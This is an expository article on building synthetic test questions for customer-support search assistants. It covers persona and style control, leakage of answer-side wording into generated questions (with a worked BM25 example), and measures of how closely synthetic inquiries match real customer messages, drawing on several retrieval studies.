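DataMorgana, the tool that Filice and colleagues built, controls the style of questions through categories of user and question. A team using it describes the types in each category in ordinary language and sets how often each type should occur. For every test item, the tool draws one type of user and one type of question, picks a document at random and puts the descriptions into a prompt. A language model then writes three candidate questions with answers, and the tool keeps one that passes its checks.

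The default lists for questions cover four choices:

- whether the question asks for a single fact or a longer explanation
- whether it opens with some information about the user
- whether it is a short or long natural sentence, or a short or long string of search terms
- whether its wording is close to the document's or far from it

Together these give 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 types of question. A team could easily add customer support categories, such as patients and doctors for a hospital or first-time and regular buyers for a shop.

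Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025*, report on a larger use of the tool. In the LiveRAG competition, 25 teams built assistants that searched 15 million web documents, and each team had two hours to answer 500 generated questions. The organisers used seven lists of question categories, including different amounts of spelling and grammar errors, and some questions needed at least two documents. They gave each question one of four personas: novice, expert, researcher or journalist. One question was "What are the main symptoms of fungal toenail infections?" The organisers chose the categories to make the test varied, which is reasonable for a competition, but a company that wants to predict how its assistant will do with customers needs to take the proportion of each category from its own inquiries.

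Question categories seem to matter more than personas for variety. Filice and colleagues generated questions from 147 medical papers and counted how many shared a run of four words with another question in the set. The share was 92.0% with a plain prompt and 37.2% with all the question and user categories. Removing the user categories raised it only to 40.1%, while removing the question categories raised it to 90.8%. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because it used four lists of question categories and only one of users. But Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) similarly found, in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, that personas made the vocabulary more varied, while adding fine detail to them made no noticeable difference.

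A model given a persona can also add details about that persona to the question. When Alaofi and colleagues asked for a journalist's version of "how much money do I need in Bangkok", the model wrote "budget for a work trip to Bangkok for a reporter". The researchers expected people writing in a second language to use simpler sentences, but the model's queries for them were no easier to read than its queries for native speakers. The model did write longer queries for voice searches and shorter ones for mobile searches. Specifying the length or channel is therefore probably more reliable than describing the customer.

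Personas may still help vary the mood of inquiries. The documentation for Ragas, a toolkit that can also generate tests, includes an "Angry Business Class Flier" persona who expects immediate solutions. An airline would want messages from such customers in its test, even if they don't make the wording more varied.

A more direct approach is to measure how customers write and have the model match it. For the banking data, Katerenchuk and colleagues controlled the form of each question (such as a fragment or a "how do I" question), its length and its formality. They drew the target length from a log-normal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are much larger. With their parameters, μ = 2.1 and σ = 0.55, the median target is e^2.1, or about 8 words, and roughly two thirds of targets fall between 5 and 14 words. They also gave the model examples of the chosen style.

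The generated questions became much more like real ones in the features the researchers controlled. They averaged 8.9 words, compared with 9.9 for real queries and 19.6 for questions from a single plain prompt. The difference between their mix of question forms and the real mix fell from 0.434 to 0.041, on a measure where 0 means no difference. Their wording was still more repetitive, with 45.1% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 72.1% in real questions.

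The paper describes rewriting as a separate step, but the prompts in its appendix already include the style instructions when the model first writes the question. The figures above therefore don't show that a separate step is necessary. The plain prompt had no style instructions, so most of the gain may have come from telling the model how customers write. If so, a support team could add the same information to its first prompt, though it would still need enough real inquiries to measure their style. Matching the style also doesn't correct unrealistic topics, such as the contents of a company's annual report, which bank customers seldom ask about.

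Before launch, a company has no inquiries of its own to measure. Husain and Shankar suggest starting with tuples, which are combinations of one value from each of several dimensions. For a support assistant, their dimensions are the type of issue, the customer's mood and whether the customer has contacted support before, so one tuple might be (billing, frustrated, follow-up). They recommend writing 20 tuples by hand, having a model produce more, and using a separate prompt to turn each one into a message. Separating the two steps makes the phrasing less repetitive.

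A team can either generate every possible combination and filter out the absurd ones, or ask a model for plausible combinations. According to Husain and Shankar, the full list guarantees coverage of unusual cases, while the model's choices are more realistic but tend to be generic. They also recommend choosing dimensions where the team expects failures. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the failure rate on such a set will probably be higher than the rate on real customer inquiries.

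Turning a tuple into a message can also change its meaning. In the guide's example, (Vegan, Italian, Multi-step) becomes a request for a "dairy-free lasagna recipe", which a beef lasagna would satisfy. A message made from a tuple alone also has no reference answer, because it isn't based on a seed inquiry or an article, so someone has to write the answer or read the assistant's replies. The shop with the sofa cover could avoid this by taking the topic and the answer from its seed and using tuples only for mood, channel and the other attributes.

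Chataigner and colleagues defined five kinds of paraphrase: changing prepositions, replacing words with synonyms, switching between active and passive, making the text more formal, and converting it into African American English. Each kind had its own rules and examples. They call this approach "user-grounded", but the rules came from earlier studies of language because privacy limits access to real users' messages. A support team with logs could search them for the patterns its own customers use.

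Many of the paraphrases were faulty even though the instructions were narrow. Three annotators checked 4,452 paraphrases for whether they followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural. When the task was to switch between active and passive, only about 33% of ChatGPT's paraphrases and 39% of DeepSeek's passed all three checks. When the task was to use synonyms, the most common fault was unnatural wording, although the annotators often disagreed about this. None of the annotators had formal expertise in the dialect, so their approval is weak evidence that its speakers would write that way.

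The researchers also asked for paraphrases without specifying what kind. An automatic classifier labeled most of these as more formal or as using synonyms, and very few as changing prepositions. The classifier made many mistakes, so the exact shares are uncertain. The pattern is still a problem for support tests, because an unguided request for five rewordings may produce five polite, well-spelled messages. All of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well the method works when answers are longer.

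### Paid paraphrasers and the limits of diversity

Before language models could do this work, companies and researchers paid people online to write paraphrases, mostly for training intent classifiers, programs that sort messages by purpose, such as "opening hours" or "account balance". Workers saw a sentence and reworded it several times. To stop them from making the same small changes, some projects gave them lists of taboo words to avoid.

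In 2023, Cegin and colleagues repeated one of these projects with ChatGPT, using the same 30 seed sentences about banking and the same taboo words. With plain instructions, ChatGPT's paraphrases contained 1,218 different words, compared with 946 in the workers' paraphrases, and their sentence structures varied more. Across all the experiments, ChatGPT cost about one six-hundredth as much as the workers. Classifiers trained on its paraphrases did better than those trained on the workers' paraphrases on three of five public datasets and about equally well on the other two.

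Variety is useful for training a classifier even when nobody would write some of the sentences, but a test needs sentences like the ones customers write. Some of ChatGPT's extra variety came from sentences that customers would be unlikely to use. About 5% of its paraphrases were oddly formal, such as "At what moment do the bank employees arrive to commence their workday?" It also avoided slang and grammatical mistakes, wrote longer sentences on average, and never shortened a name like "New York" to "NY", as people often do.

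The question about bank employees would also fail the equivalence check in a support test. Staff usually arrive before the bank opens, so a correct answer could bring a customer there too early. One of the researchers checked every ChatGPT paraphrase and judged them all valid, including this one, which does belong under "opening hours".

This kind of writing scores higher on common measures of diversity. Filice and colleagues found that questions from simulated experts scored as more diverse than those from simulated non-experts on every measure they used. They attribute this to technical terms, which are so specific that few questions share them. A furniture shop could therefore raise its diversity score by having every simulated customer write about RMAs and SKUs.

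The same study compares DataMorgana's questions with real questions that people had asked, all answerable from Wikipedia. Of the real questions, 35.7% shared a run of four words with another question, compared with 14.0% of DataMorgana's questions about the same passages. But the real questions were less alike in meaning, as measured with embeddings. People had used the same phrases to ask about a wider range of things. A synthetic set could therefore become more realistic by repeating ordinary phrases more often.

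Another way to get natural wording is to hide the seed from the writer. *Boosting Search Performance Using Query Variations* (2018) describes a collection called UQV100, for which workers read a short story about someone who needed information and then typed their own search. They produced 10,835 searches for 100 topics. The furniture shop could similarly give a model a description of a customer who has received the wrong colour and wants to know about postage, without showing it Marta's message. The model then can't copy her sentence structure, though it may copy the description's. According to *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026), earlier studies found that searches written by models from such descriptions were diverse but still differed systematically from people's.

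## Generated questions that reuse the wording of the answer

A customer who is locked out after buying a phone knows what has gone wrong but may not know the terms the help article uses, such as "two-factor authentication". A model that writes a test question from the article can easily copy those terms. The question then has answer-side wording, meaning terms that a customer would know only after reading the answer. This wording usually makes the article easier to find, so the test may overstate how well the search works for customers.

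Question sets generated from documents are the most likely to reuse the answer's wording, because the model has the article in its prompt. Sets seeded with inquiries can also reuse it. For example, a model that rewords "it keeps asking for a code I don't have" can add "two-factor authentication" from its general knowledge without seeing the article.

### How BM25 scores two versions of one request

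BM25, the keyword formula that favours rare words, gives each query word a weight. In one common version, this is

w = ln((N + 1) / (n + 0.5)),

where N is the number of passages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. The passage's score is the sum, over all the words in the query, of

w × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A)),

where f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average length. The constant k controls how much repetitions add, and b controls how much the formula penalises long passages. The example below uses k = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the settings in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*.

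Suppose the correct passage reads: "Reset two-factor authentication. After signing in with a backup code, open Security settings and choose Reset two-factor authentication. Remove the old device and register the new device." If the passage is of average length, a matching word that occurs once adds its weight to the passage's score, and one that occurs twice adds 1.31 times its weight. The table uses invented counts for an index of 1,000 passages and treats "two-factor" as one word.

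| Query word | Passages containing it | Weight | Times in the correct passage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| locked | 20 | 3.89 | 0 | 0 |
| out | 300 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| after | 400 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 |
| changing | 80 | 2.52 | 0 | 0 |
| phones | 50 | 2.99 | 0 | 0 |
| **"locked out after changing phones"** | | | | **0.9** |
| reset | 40 | 3.21 | 2 | 4.20 |
| two-factor | 10 | 4.56 | 2 | 5.97 |
| authentication | 15 | 4.17 | 2 | 5.46 |
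| on | 900 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 950 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| new | 300 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.20 |
| device | 60 | 2.81 | 2 | 3.68 |
| **"reset two-factor authentication on a new device"** | | | | **20.6** |

The customer's version shares only the word "after" with the correct passage. A passage of the same length about notifications on phones with a locked screen, containing "phones" and "locked" once each, would score 2.99 + 3.89, or about 6.9 points, and rank above the correct one. Many search engines treat "phone" and "phones" as the same word, but that wouldn't help here because the article uses "device".

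The simplest measure of overlap is the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage. This is 1/5 = 0.20 for the customer's version and 6/7 = 0.86 for the technical one. Weighting each word by its rarity widens the gap, giving 0.08 and 0.99. The weighted measure is more useful for finding leaks because shared words like "a" or "after" reveal very little.

High overlap doesn't prove a leak, though. A customer who copies an error number from the screen shares a rare word with the right article, and a realistic test should include such messages. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) attributes the strength of keyword search on company questions to exact terms like these. In a test on about 150 questions, BM25 still scored 63.9% with reworded questions, compared with 51.8% for dense retrieval.

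### Why dense retrieval gains too

Dense retrieval can match texts that share no words, but it still computes each embedding from the words in the text. When a question and an article both contain "two-factor authentication", their embeddings are likely to be close. If a customer instead writes "locked out after changing phones", the match depends on the embedding model having learned that changing phones often causes problems with two-factor login. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) lists a "literal bias", a preference for passages that repeat the query's wording, among the weaknesses of dense retrievers.

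The technical question also gives more information. It rules out a forgotten password, which "locked out" does not. To measure the effect of wording alone, a researcher has to change the words while keeping the customer's need the same.

Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *What the Query Remembers*, measured how shared wording affects searches for classical Arabic poems. One of them rewrote the quoted words in 79 searches by hand, keeping the request, the proper names and roughly the same length. The share of searches with the right poem in the first five results fell from 100% to 64.6% for BM25, and from 86.1% to 67.1% for the strongest dense model. BM25 had led by 14 points before the rewriting, and afterwards the two were about level. Another dense model, gte, fell further than BM25, from 78.5% to 40.5%, so a team can't assume that using dense retrieval will keep shared wording from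 inflating its test results.

Poems differ greatly from support articles, and quoting a line is a stronger hint than using a technical term. Results from the LiveRAG competition support the same conclusion, though less firmly. In *LiveRAG*, Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of 895 generated questions from how well the competing systems answered them. Questions worded like their source documents were easier than those worded differently, and questions written as an expert were slightly easier than those written as a novice, which the researchers attribute to specific terms that help the search. However, most differences between question categories were not statistically significant.

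### Answer-side terms without sight of the documents

*The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* is the most detailed study of how often models add such terms. It uses the 100 web search topics of UQV100, the collection in which people read a short story about someone's need and typed a search. In one story, a friend is worried about their health after visiting the UK during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", while a language model produced "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob".

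Eight models wrote 77,004 searches under five kinds of prompt. Three gave the model only the story, with either a plain request, an instruction to write as an expert, or an instruction to avoid ideas that the story didn't support. The other two deliberately revealed material from relevant documents, either as excerpts or as a list of ten characteristic terms.

The researchers extracted the words and phrases, which they call concepts, from every search. They classed a concept as answer-side only if it met all five of these conditions:

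- None of the people who searched on the topic had used it.
- It didn't appear in the story, even as a close paraphrase.
- It was among the 200 most characteristic terms of the topic's relevant documents and occurred in at least two of them.
- It wasn't on a list of generic words or very common in the document collection.
- It wasn't a common English word, unless it was a name or part of a phrase.

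By this definition, 7.40% of the non-generic concepts were answer-side, and such concepts occurred in 97 of the 100 topics. The share was 6.84% with the plain prompt, 8.02% with document excerpts and 10.16% with the list of terms. Revealing the documents therefore raised the rate, but most of it was already present with the plain prompt. The topic accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the average rates, far more than the prompt or the model.

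The automatic label is only moderately accurate. Three people reviewed 220 of the flagged concepts and judged where a searcher could have got each one. They decided that 45.5% would require research, below the 50% minimum the researchers had set before the study. Including concepts that someone might know from personal experience raises the precision to 68.2%. The rest were common knowledge or appeared in the story. If the reviewed sample is typical, between 3.4% and 5.0% of non-generic concepts were answer-side, rather than the 7.40% that were flagged.

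The paper counts common knowledge as a second kind of intrusion, on the grounds that people could know these terms but wouldn't naturally put them in a first search. The main evidence is that nobody in the sample had done so, but a larger sample might have included someone who did. The rate also depends heavily on the cut-off for characteristic terms. In a sensitivity check, it fell from 6.2% to 1.9% when the researchers used the top 10 terms instead of the top 200.

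### What the flagged terms do to search results

The same study deleted the flagged terms from 14,755 searches and measured the effect with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The score fell by 0.066, or 0.47 standard deviations. Deleting the same number of other content words lowered the score less, by a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. Replacing the flagged terms with equally rare words that people had used recovered part of the loss.

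nDCG@10 also fell slightly when the researchers added a flagged term to 289 searches that had none. This may be partly because the new term brought up documents nobody had assessed for relevance, which nDCG@10 treats as irrelevant. A measure that makes more allowance for unassessed documents rose slightly.

Across all the searches, the type of prompt explained 0.9% of the variation in nDCG@10, and adding the share of flagged terms raised this to 2.1%. The increase stayed below 2 percentage points with every search method tested. Searches written by models produced very different results from those written by people, but the flagged terms were not the main cause.

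A team that finds a gap between its scores on synthetic and real questions can't assume that the gap arises mainly because the generator leaked wording from the answer into the questions, even if the team can point to several leaked terms. Differences in length, topic and other vocabulary may matter more.

Leakage could still matter despite this figure, which measures only variation between searches. An advantage shared by every question would raise the average without explaining any of that variation. Mislabelled concepts also weaken the measured relationship. The deletion test gives a rough idea of the effect on the average. About 32% of the searches written from the story alone contained a flagged term, so a loss of 0.066 on each would lower the overall average by about 0.02. That is noticeable but modest compared with the 0.203 average for people's own searches, and deleting any useful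 word would cause some of the loss. Leakage could be worse in a document-generated set, where the model reads the article before writing every question.

### Removing the overlap from patent questions

Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026) tested a document-generated set more directly in *FORMBENCH*. A model wrote each question from a passage in a US patent for a product such as a paint, medicine or food, with instructions not to quote the passage. BM25 did well on the full set, which did not surprise the researchers, since the questions came from the passages.

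They then had a different model, GPT-4o, rewrite 1,500 of the questions in up to three rounds. On average, the share of a question's vocabulary that also appeared in its passage, weighted by rarity, fell from 0.687 to 0.264. The table gives nDCG@10 for BM25 and for the dense model Qwen3 before and after training on other questions from the same benchmark.

| Version of the questions | BM25 | Qwen3 | Qwen3 after training |
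|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3765 | 0.2381 | 0.4149 |
| Rewritten once | 0.2937 | 0.2203 | 0.3721 |
| Overlap cut to 75% of the original or less | 0.1348 | 0.1550 | 0.2665 |
| Overlap cut to 50% of the original or less | 0.0853 | 0.1229 | 0.2161 |

BM25 lost 77% of its score and dropped from third place to sixth. Six dense models lost between 43% and 52%, and a seventh, from OpenAI, had already scored almost nothing. Venugopal and colleagues attribute the dense models' similar losses to a general effect of rewriting, and BM25's additional loss to its reliance on exact words. If they are right, a general loss of 48% would have taken BM25 to about 0.20, and only the further fall to 0.0853 would be due to word matching.

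But nobody has independently checked whether the rewritten questions kept their meaning, as Venugopal and colleagues acknowledge. One patent question asks about "N,N-bis(p-aminoaryl)amide" in printing compositions, and a rewriter that has to avoid the passage's rare words may replace the compound's name with a vaguer description that fits several patents. Some of the loss would then come from questions that no longer identify the right passage. The general loss could also come partly from a real dependence on shared words, since dense models lost accuracy in the poetry experiment even when the request stayed the same.

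The first rewrite is probably better evidence than the last, because the model didn't yet have to meet an overlap target. BM25 lost 22% at that stage, while the two versions of Qwen3 lost 7% and 10%. A similar check would be easy to run on support questions, where customers and articles often use different names for the same thing, but the drop could be quite different in size.

### Rewriting with the answer in view

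*Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares rewrites made with and without access to the answer. The original questions came from later in a conversation and made sense only in context, such as one that referred to alpacas as "they". GPT-4o rewrote these questions to stand alone, receiving only the conversation in one condition, as human rewriters had, and also the correct document and the answer in the other.

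Mean reciprocal rank gives a question 1 point if the search puts the right document first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to fifth place. On this measure, scaled from 0 to 100, the search scored 37.70 with the human rewrites, 43.41 with the model's rewrites without the answer, and 61.31 with the model's rewrites with the answer.

Zheng and colleagues also measured leakage directly. They took the names and other specific entities that a rewrite added to the conversation and calculated the share that appeared in the document or answer. This share averaged 10.2% when the model had seen the answer, 6.0% when it hadn't, and 5.8% for human rewriters. The human rewriters hadn't seen the documents, so some matches must be due to coincidence or general knowledge.

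Copied names may not account for the whole 18-point improvement. The model could also have reused ordinary words from the document, which this measure doesn't count. And it probably made fewer mistakes about what the customer meant, because a rewriter who has seen the answer is less likely to misread the question. In one example, a human rewriter took "their" to mean camelids in general when the person was asking about alpacas.

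Showing the answer to the writer therefore guards against meaning drift, as Hamman and colleagues intended, but it can also leak the answer's wording into the question, and a higher search score could come from either effect. The researchers wanted rewrites for training a search system, where leaked wording may help, but in a test set it makes the result harder to trust.

### Comparing the remedies

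Hiding the article from the writer removes the most direct source of leaked words. This is simple for an inquiry-seeded set because the model needs only the customer's message. For a document-generated set, the writer could work from a description of the customer's situation, as people did for UQV100, but a model that bases the description on the article may include the article's terms. Hiding the article also doesn't stop a model from using terms it knows from general knowledge. In the web search study, a third of the searches written with the plain prompt contained a flagged term even though the models had seen only the story.

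Telling the model which words to avoid only partly helps. The instruction to avoid unsupported ideas reduced that third to 20.7%. *OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter prompt to create training questions, forbidding rare words, names, dates and distinctive phrases from the source document. Names and dates leaked in only 1.7% to 6.4% of cases, but the questions still reused plenty of ordinary vocabulary. In questions about US congressional hearings, 35.9% of the content words also appeared in the source passage, compared with 10.2% in the benchmark's own questions.

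A ban on reusing the answer's wording can also remove words that customers use. If people regularly write "backup code" because the login page displays it, excluding the phrase would make the test unrealistically hard.

Filtering questions after they are generated lets a team check their actual wording. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, rejected generated questions that shared any run of four words with the source text, or that scored above 0.35 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They then had a model paraphrase each surviving question and applied the filter again. Of 2,306 questions, 1,945 survived, and the final balanced set had 951. BM25 still ranked the right passage first for 36.3% of them. The figure was 22.7% for human questions about research papers, but the documents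 were too different for this comparison to show much about how much leakage remained.

ROUGE-L also depends on the length of the passage. The technical question about two-factor authentication shares six words, in the same order, with the 27-word passage above. Its score is 2 × 6 / (7 + 27) = 0.353, so the filter would narrowly reject it. If the same text were part of a 200-word passage, the score would be 2 × 6 / (7 + 200) = 0.058, and the question would pass with all its technical terms.

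The web search study filtered by vocabulary instead. It chose the searches with the fewest flagged terms from several hundred candidates per topic, and for 99 of the 100 topics it found a search with no flagged terms. Five candidates were enough for 95 topics. Choosing only by flagged terms lowered nDCG@10 from 0.176 to 0.157, but also requiring vocabulary that many people had used brought it back to 0.174. The method worked because the collection had about 50 people's searches on each topic, which showed what people normally type. A support team can get similar evidence from its logs only after launch.

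Another model is a poor substitute for human reviewers in judging whether a customer would know a term. When six language models were given the reviewers' task, they classed as common knowledge between 16% and 32% of the terms that the reviewers thought would need research. The models agreed with one another much more than with the reviewers, so a vote among several models wouldn't fix the problem.

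After rejecting the rewordings in an inquiry-seeded set that have drifted, the team can list the words in each remaining one that appear in the article but not in the seed inquiry. It can then check how often customers use those words in logged inquiries on the same topic. If 3% of customers with login problems write "authenticator", about 3% of the rewordings on that topic can use it too.

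## Whether synthetic inquiries resemble what customers write

Using "authenticator" as often as customers do makes only one word in a test set realistic. A whole set can match real inquiries, or differ from them, in four respects:

- which needs occur
- what share of the inquiries each need has
- how people word each need
- how many inquiries have no answer in the knowledge base

A synthetic set can match real inquiries in some of these ways and not in others. The furniture shop's set could imitate its customers' typing perfectly and still include ten times too many questions about mattress care. These proportions affect the score. If the shop's assistant resolves 90% of delivery questions and 50% of refund questions, a test with equal numbers of each gives 70%. If four fifths of the real questions are about refunds, the assistant resolves only 58% of them overall. A team that knows the real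 shares can correct the score by reweighting the topics, but reweighting can't account for customer needs that are missing from the set.

### What rewording real inquiries preserves

Rewording can preserve customers' needs and their proportions if the team samples its seeds fairly from a full year of logs and all its channels, and keeps the same number of rewordings of each seed. Seeds from December alone would include too many inquiries about late parcels. The proportions also shift if the checks reject more rewordings on some topics than on others, so the team should either replace the rejected ones or give every seed the same total weight.

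Paraphrasing can't add a customer need that is missing from the seed inquiries. If one logged inquiry in a hundred is about missing screws, a random sample of 200 seeds has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of including none of them. With 50 seeds, the chance is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). Writing fifty paraphrases of each seed instead of five makes the test set ten times larger but doesn't change these chances. The logs also lack some inquiries that customers will make later, such as questions about a product that isn't on sale yet.

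The logs include inquiries that the knowledge base can't answer, but a team that wants a reference answer for every seed may discard them. It could instead keep them and use a refusal or a transfer to a person as the reference answer.

### Measuring topics and wording

In the live system that *The Coverage Illusion* describes, real queries averaged 7 words and synthetic ones 10 to 20. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) compared 51 real search queries with 31 synthetic ones and also found that the synthetic queries were longer on average.

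Real inquiries can also be long. *Search Arena* (2025) collected prompts from 11,650 people using AI models with web search, and the prompts averaged 57.1 words. People can also word the same task differently depending on the tool. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (2024), people trying to work out where a photo was taken wrote an average of 4.19 words to a search engine and 6.06 to a language model. They phrased 17% of their queries as questions with the search engine and 73% with the model. The shop should therefore compare synthetic chat messages with real chat messages, and synthetic searches with real searches.

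For topics, a common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets have identical topic shares and 1 bit when they have no topic in common. For each topic, let p be its share of the real inquiries, q its share of the synthetic ones, and m the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ p × log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q × log₂(q / m),

where each sum runs over all the topics. Here is an invented example with three.

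| Topic | Real (p) | Synthetic (q) | Average (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Refunds | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Accounts | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Refunds add nothing to either sum because their two shares are equal. The first sum is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.192, and the second is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) = 0.168. The average of the two sums is the divergence, 0.18 bits.

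The divergence depends on how the team defines its topics. If the team merged delivery and accounts into one topic, both sets would have 70% of their inquiries in that topic and 30% in refunds, and the divergence would be zero. The divergence also doesn't measure differences in wording.

A team can compare the wording of synthetic and real questions by its effect on search. It runs one of each about the same need, then divides the number of documents returned by both searches by the total number of distinct documents returned. If each search returns five documents and three are shared, there are seven distinct documents, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. Two questions can be worded quite differently and still have a high overlap.

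A stricter check is to train a classifier to tell real inquiries from synthetic ones, then test it on inquiries it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of each, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) uses two such classifiers on customer conversations, a small language model that processes words in context and a classifier that only counts words. If the word-counting classifier succeeds, vocabulary alone is enough to identify the synthetic text.

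Classifiers can usually tell simulated users from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 20 language models that played users in coding and writing tasks. A simple classifier distinguished the models from real users with 94.7% to 99.6% accuracy, even though the 20 included recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

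A classifier can be highly accurate even if the difference it detects hardly matters for a test. For example, the synthetic messages might always end with a full stop, which hardly affects an assistant. Repeating the classification with less information helps identify which differences the classifier relies on. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of web research questions about Korea, has a verified part and a synthetic part. Given one question from each part, a classifier that used the text picked out the synthetic one about 89% of the time. A classifier that used only each question's category did so about 78% of the time. The researchers attribute much of the difference between the two parts to the synthetic questions' greater length and different mix of categories.

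People can also judge realism. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), a language model wrote searches for research papers after seeing examples of human searches. When judges compared 150 of these searches with human-written ones, without knowing which were which, most judgments were ties. Searches written this way clearly beat those a model wrote without examples, which tended to be too specific and too formal. This is encouraging for teams that have some real inquiries to use as examples. But judges who see only two searches at a time can't notice when a set has too many on one subject.

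*Validating Search Query Simulations* (Kruff, Bernard and Schaer, 2026) examines how closely different measures of the similarity between simulated and real queries agree. It reviews 24 papers and sorts the measures into those that compare the queries themselves and those that compare their search results. It then calculates many of the measures on four collections of queries. Standard search scores such as precision and nDCG had an average correlation of 0.77 with one another, so reporting several of them adds little. Similarity between the queries themselves had an average correlation of only 0.41 with the overlap of their search results, which means that one accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the other. Query length and similar statistics had no consistent relationship with the other measures.

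A good result on one measure therefore doesn't establish a good result on another, and Kruff and colleagues recommend using measures from both groups. But they compared each simulated query with a real one for the same task. Even perfect agreement on every pair wouldn't show whether the tasks occur in the right proportions or how many inquiries the assistant should decline, so a support team needs to check those too.

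### A university chatbot in Warsaw

*Beyond Benchmark Scores*, by Filip Kucia and Barbara Gawlik of the Warsaw University of Technology, covers all four respects and the effect on search results. Their faculty was building a chatbot to answer students' questions about timetables, scholarships, courses and procedures, using its web pages and PDFs. They had Gemini Notebook, a Google tool for working with documents, generate 1,851 questions from these sources. They also surveyed students about what they had recently needed to know and, after removing duplicates, had 322 questions from 89 people.

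| | Generated from documents | Written by students |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of the three largest topics | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share of the three most-used sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Not directly evaluable | 0% | 49% |
| Hit@5 with three search settings | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.53 to 0.55 |

For the students, the rows on sources and Hit@5 cover only the 165 questions that the researchers could match to a source.

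The generated questions are worded very differently from the ones students wrote. A generated question might ask in a full sentence which administrative requirements apply to registering for the following semester, but students wrote "Session end date?" or "Timetable?" If one picked a question at random from each set, the generated one would be longer about 96% of the time.

The mix of topics differs too, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.203 bits, slightly more than in the three-topic example. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. The academic calendar made up another 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones. Thesis procedures were about five times as common among the generated questions as among the students' questions, and internships about four times as common.

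The larger size of the generated set doesn't explain these differences. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 questions from it. The samples' topics diverged from those of the full set by an average of only 0.016 bits. The search setting that scored 0.896 on the full set scored at least 0.824 on every sample, compared with 0.527 on the students' questions.

The mix of topics doesn't explain the whole fall in Hit@5 either, because the score was lower for students' questions in six of the seven largest topics that the two sets shared. The exception was class schedules, where a word like "timetable" easily matches the main schedule page. In the other topics, short wording probably made the search harder, but students may also have wanted different pages from the ones the generator asked about. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

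The search's scores of 0.53 to 0.55 on the students' questions are low compared with its scores on the generated ones, but even they may overstate how well it works. Kucia and Gawlik calculated the score of a system that ignores the question and always returns the five pages students asked about most. This fixed list scores 0.545 on the students' questions, the same as the best of the three search settings, and only 0.233 on the generated ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the search, because they chose the five pages using the same questions they scored them on. Choosing the pages from half of the students' questions and scoring them on the other half would probably lower the result. Still, a quarter of the questions with a source needed the same page, the academic calendar, so a search could score quite well on real questions by handling a few pages correctly.

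The 49% of questions that the researchers couldn't match to a source includes some that depend on a student's own records, some about live information that the pages don't contain, and some too vague to match to one document. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many topics are missing a page. An assistant should respond to a vague question by asking for clarification, but for live information it might only need to link to another system. The unmatched share was high even for popular subjects such as class schedules, where the researchers could match only 47% of questions to a source.

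The study has several weaknesses, most of which its authors acknowledge. People answering a survey make less effort than people who need help, so real messages to the chatbot may be longer. Each student contributed between three and four questions on average, so the figures are less certain than if 322 separate people had each written one. Only one of two annotators labelled each question, so there is no estimate of how often they would disagree. A wrong label makes a correct search result count as a miss. Wrong labels probably affect the students' questions more, since a generated question starts from a known document. Removing duplicates may also have made the questions seem less concentrated on popular topics than they were.

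The generator used default settings, with no instructions about length or topics. A prompt describing how students write would probably have narrowed the difference in length, as it did for Katerenchuk and colleagues' banking questions. But it wouldn't have covered the mix of topics, since a team needs some real questions to learn that a quarter of the answerable ones concern the academic calendar. Kucia and Gawlik suggest collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch and comparing them with the synthetic set on topics, length, sources and the share that the documents can't answer.

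### Messages to live customer chatbots

An older paper, *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020), published the first messages that customers sent to three live chatbots over 15 days. The chatbots belonged to a mattress shop, a seller of fitness supplements and an online gaming company. Like most support bots at the time, these chatbots relied on intent classifiers with a fixed list of intents, such as "price of a mattress".

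Messages that fitted none of the intents, called "out-of-scope" messages, made up 42% of the total at the mattress shop, 54% at the supplement seller and 72% at the gaming company. The experts who wrote the training examples had studied past messages and tried to write like users, but they wrote no out-of-scope examples because the possibilities were endless.

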